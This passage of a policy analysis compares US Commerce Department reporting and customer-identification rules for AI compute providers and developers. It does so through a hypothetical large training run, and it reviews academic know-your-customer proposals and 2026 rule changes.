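| Customer identity | Absent | Absent | Kept for foreign customers; sent on an event | Kept; produced on request |
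| Training-run size and dates | Produced on request | Sent on schedule; details produced on request | Sent on an event | Kept where needed to prove compliance; produced on request |
| Cluster location | Produced on request | Absent | Absent | Sent on schedule, and on an event for a new country; kept |
| Chip inventory | Absent | Absent | Absent | Sent on schedule; kept |
| Usage logs | Absent | Absent | Account logins only: kept; sent on an event | Kept; produced on request |
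| Model weight security | Produced on request | Produced on request | Sent on an event | Kept; produced on request |
| Red-team results | Produced on request | Produced on request | Absent | Absent |

The survey column is based on Biden's order because BIS never published the questionnaire. For the survey and the quarterly proposal, "produced on request" means answering BIS's questions. Companies did not have to keep the evidence behind their answers. The Diffusion Framework column applies only to operators that had accepted validated end user (VEU) status.

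### One training run under every rule

Assume all the rules are in force in 2025. A developer in Jakarta rents 120,000 Nvidia H100 chips from an American cloud provider, 72,000 in Texas and 48,000 in Brazil. It trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 49 days, and plans to keep the weights private. The provider has VEU status and owns 800,000 H100s worldwide, so its Brazilian site is within the 7 percent limit. BIS never set a threshold for the cloud rule, so assume one of 10²⁶ operations, as in Biden's order.

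The developer does not have to send Commerce anything. It is not a US person, so it files no quarterly notices, and under the cloud rule the provider does the reporting. Commerce hears only from the provider, which may have to make four filings:

- a request for permission to rent out the chips for this run, because the customer is based outside the allied countries (the condition covers the Texas chips as well as the Brazilian ones)
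- a report on the foreign customer's training run, due 15 days after the deal
- a quarterly notice of the cluster, if the provider is building or acquiring it, followed by answers to BIS's questions
- a chip accounting every February and August.

Commerce learns the customer's identity from both the permission request and the training report, but the two can point to different countries. BIS made permission depend on where the customer is headquartered, whereas the training report names the individuals who ultimately own the customer. If a Canadian investor owns the Jakarta company, the permission request correctly points to Indonesia, and the training report correctly points to Canada as well.

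The same two filings are likely to include estimates of the run's size and dates. If the developer later extends the run to 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, the provider may not have to update its training report, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to require corrections only to reports that were "inaccurate when filed". The provider's usage logs would show the larger total, but BIS would have to ask for them.

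The hardware figures are harder to reconcile. The provider lists chips by building in the chip accounting, but in the quarterly notice it reports a cluster if the linked machines exceed 10²⁰ operations per second. BIS had not settled which number format to use for that threshold or whether a link between distant sites counts.

| How the provider measures the cluster | Sites counted together | Sites counted separately |
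|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 1.2 × 10²⁰, reportable | Nothing to report |
| 8-bit numbers | 2.4 × 10²⁰, reportable | Texas only, 1.4 × 10²⁰ |

The provider could defend any of these four answers, and none would match the chip accounting without some arithmetic. If it also followed the accounting paragraph literally, despite its probable drafting error, it would leave the chips installed in Brazil out of the itemized list.

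Commerce could receive up to three accounts of how the model's weights are protected: the training report, the answers to BIS's quarterly questions, and the outside assessor's yearly attestation. The assessor examines the data center's security controls. A theft by one of the developer's own employees might therefore appear in the training report while the data center still passed its assessment.

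BIS would also have trouble matching the filings. The training report covers the type of chip but not the building it is in, and the chip accounting covers buildings without identifying the customers using them. If the provider has H100s at 30 sites, neither filing shows that the Jakarta run is using the ones in Brazil. The permission request might link the run to those chips, but BIS did not specify what the request had to contain.

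If the provider's own filings agreed, that would prove little, since a mistake in one could easily be copied into the next. BIS would have a better check if two companies reported the same run independently, as could happen if the Jakarta developer trained its model through a Delaware subsidiary. The subsidiary would be a US person and would have to file quarterly notices. The provider would also have to report the run if it knew that the subsidiary was acting on behalf of its foreign parent.

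Even honest companies could then disagree about whether there was anything to report. Suppose the subsidiary calculates from the model's design that a run will take 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is what the chips would perform at 40 percent of their peak speed. If the provider assumes 34 percent, it estimates 9.4 × 10²⁵ for the same chips and number of days, so only the subsidiary reports the run.

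A run could also be reported twice if an American reseller was involved. BIS counted resellers as providers, so a reseller in Virginia that rented the chips to the Jakarta developer would have to report the run. The company that owned the chips might also have to report the run if it knew about it, even though its customer was American. BIS let resellers adopt the chip owner's identification program but made no similar arrangement for training reports.

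### Changing one fact at a time

If the developer were a Seattle company with only American owners instead of the Jakarta company, the cloud rule would not apply to the account, so the provider would not have to keep an identification file or report the run. The Seattle company would have to report the run itself and answer questions about red-team tests. No one had to send Commerce test results for the Jakarta model, so Commerce would learn more about the testing of an American model than of a foreign one.

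But Commerce would depend on the Seattle company to come forward. The provider's cluster notice and chip accounting would show that the chips existed, but not who was renting them. Only providers with VEU status had to investigate their end users and keep the results for five years, so a provider with that status would probably have some record of the customer.

If the Jakarta developer instead plans a run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the provider needs no permission and files no training report. It still reports its hardware and keeps its usage logs and the customer's identification file, which the cloud rule requires for foreign customers of any size. An investigator could reconstruct the run from the provider's records, but nothing sent to Commerce would give the investigator a reason to ask for them. For an American customer with a run of this size, the provider would not have to keep an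 identification file.

The requirements change most when the American provider is replaced with a Tokyo company that owns its machines in Japan and Brazil. Neither the quarterly rule nor the cloud rule covers that company. If it has VEU status, it must still account for its chips, keep usage logs and get permission for the Jakarta run. BIS could impose those conditions on a foreign company because BIS controlled the supply of chips. Its other rules depended on the firm's nationality or location.

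Even the two proposals' definitions of "US person" differed. Suppose the Tokyo company opens a data center in Texas as a branch rather than a US subsidiary. The cloud proposal's definition included any person located in the United States, companies as well as individuals. The quarterly proposal limited that category to individuals. The Tokyo company might therefore have to report a foreign customer's training run in Texas but not the cluster it ran on.

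### What researchers had proposed for cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), published in the month that Biden signed his order, proposed dividing customers by how much computing power they used. The scheme would have covered both Americans and foreigners, but only above a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested initially setting near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. Providers would have kept files on both the Seattle and Jakarta developers, but not on a foreign design studio renting one small server.

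The proposed files were more detailed than BIS's. They would have included proof of incorporation, directors, the purpose of the computing, and the owners' government identification numbers. Providers would also have kept records of large requests they refused. BIS set no clear retention period for such records.

Egan and Heim wanted providers to report only customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs included unclear funding, links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models typically used. A provider could therefore have kept records on an ordinary American customer without ever sending them to the government. By contrast, BIS's cloud proposal would have required providers to report every foreign customer with a large enough training run, even if the customer's plans were harmless.

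Their scheme also had providers count chip-hours and set warnings for customers who approached the threshold gradually, for example at 50 and 80 percent. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the run of 9.5 × 10²⁵ would have set off both warnings without requiring a full check. Egan and Heim expected few customers to stop so close to the threshold, because most use either far less computing power or far more. That may be true of customers with no reason to hide, but a threshold gives others a reason to stay just under it. The paper describes bank customers who split up deposits to stay under a threshold.

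To catch developers who divided a run among several companies, it recommended that providers compare information without revealing their customer lists. BIS's proposed consortium would have used similar methods, but its membership was voluntary and its purpose was to detect cyberattacks.

Five months later, after BIS had published the cloud proposal, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) recommended extending customer identification to American developers of frontier models. It also proposed using providers' records to check what developers reported about themselves. In the Seattle case, BIS could then have compared the developer's notice with the provider's record of how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

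Much of this evidence already existed. From public documents and conversations with providers, Heim and colleagues concluded that providers routinely collected:

- customer details, such as names, addresses and payment cards
- billing data, including the hardware rented and the hours of use
- measurements of whole clusters, such as power consumption and network traffic.

Some also measured how busy individual chips were. Providers generally could not inspect a customer's code or training data.

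The paper's comparison of these records shows a weakness in BIS's proposal, which did not include chip-hours in the required customer file. Chip-hours are the better evidence of how large a run could have been. Customers can fake much of their identifying information, but they can hardly alter the hours a provider bills them for.

Billing data has limits too, because it gives BIS a maximum for a customer's computation but doesn't show how the customer used it. At full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, 120,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 49 days. The customer might have trained one model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would be reportable, or ten models with 2 × 10²⁵ each, which would not. Heim and colleagues suggested asking customers to declare what they were doing and comparing the declaration with patterns in power use and network traffic.

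Software can help recognize those patterns. The paper cites research in which classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. It also warns that the tests were more uniform than real data centers, and that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator. Such software is better suited to choosing which customers to question.

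None of BIS's rules required firms to routinely send detailed usage logs to the government. Heim and colleagues proposed that regulators could request high-level usage data, while providers kept detailed records confidential unless an investigation or legal proceeding required them. This seems better than routine reporting, because detailed logs reveal a great deal about a customer's business and most would never interest an investigator. The more serious gap is that only VEUs had to create and keep usage logs, so other providers might have already deleted theirs when a regulator asked for them.

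Provider records are a weaker check when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Google trains models in its own data centers, and Heim and colleagues also pointed to OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. They warned that such partners might collude on false reports, and suggested outside scrutiny and a whistleblower program. Both papers proposed covering a company's internal computing, but BIS's cloud proposal was based on customer accounts, so a provider training its own model would have had no customer file to keep.

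BIS could not have extended the cloud proposal to Americans, because IEEPA covers only transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Heim and colleagues thought a domestic scheme would probably need new legislation. They also thought the Defense Production Act did not provide for ongoing exchanges of information or for verifying that information.

### Whether a federal duty fills the gaps in late 2026

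BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access to chips fills part of the gap for foreign providers. The cloud proposal would not have applied to the Tokyo company. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule applies to covered chips anywhere in the world, so the Tokyo company could need a license if it began renting significant computing power to a company based in China.

The new rule would do much less about the Jakarta run. Indonesia is not under a US arms embargo, so the restriction on serving customers from embargoed countries would not apply. Commerce could learn from the shipment reports that a supplier had sent 48,000 chips to Brazil, but not who rented them or what model they trained.

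*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rule as bringing closer scrutiny of chip sales to outside data centers abroad. The new license requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers, so it appears not to apply to a data center in Texas whose chips have never left the United States.

In the same rule, BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Framework. This ended the only duty to keep usage logs and removed the export classification that determined which training runs needed permission.

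As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require American developers to report their training runs, or cloud providers to keep an identification file on every American customer that trains a large model. Under Trump's June 2026 order, developers may let officials examine a model before its release, but no standing rule requires them to hand over red-team results.
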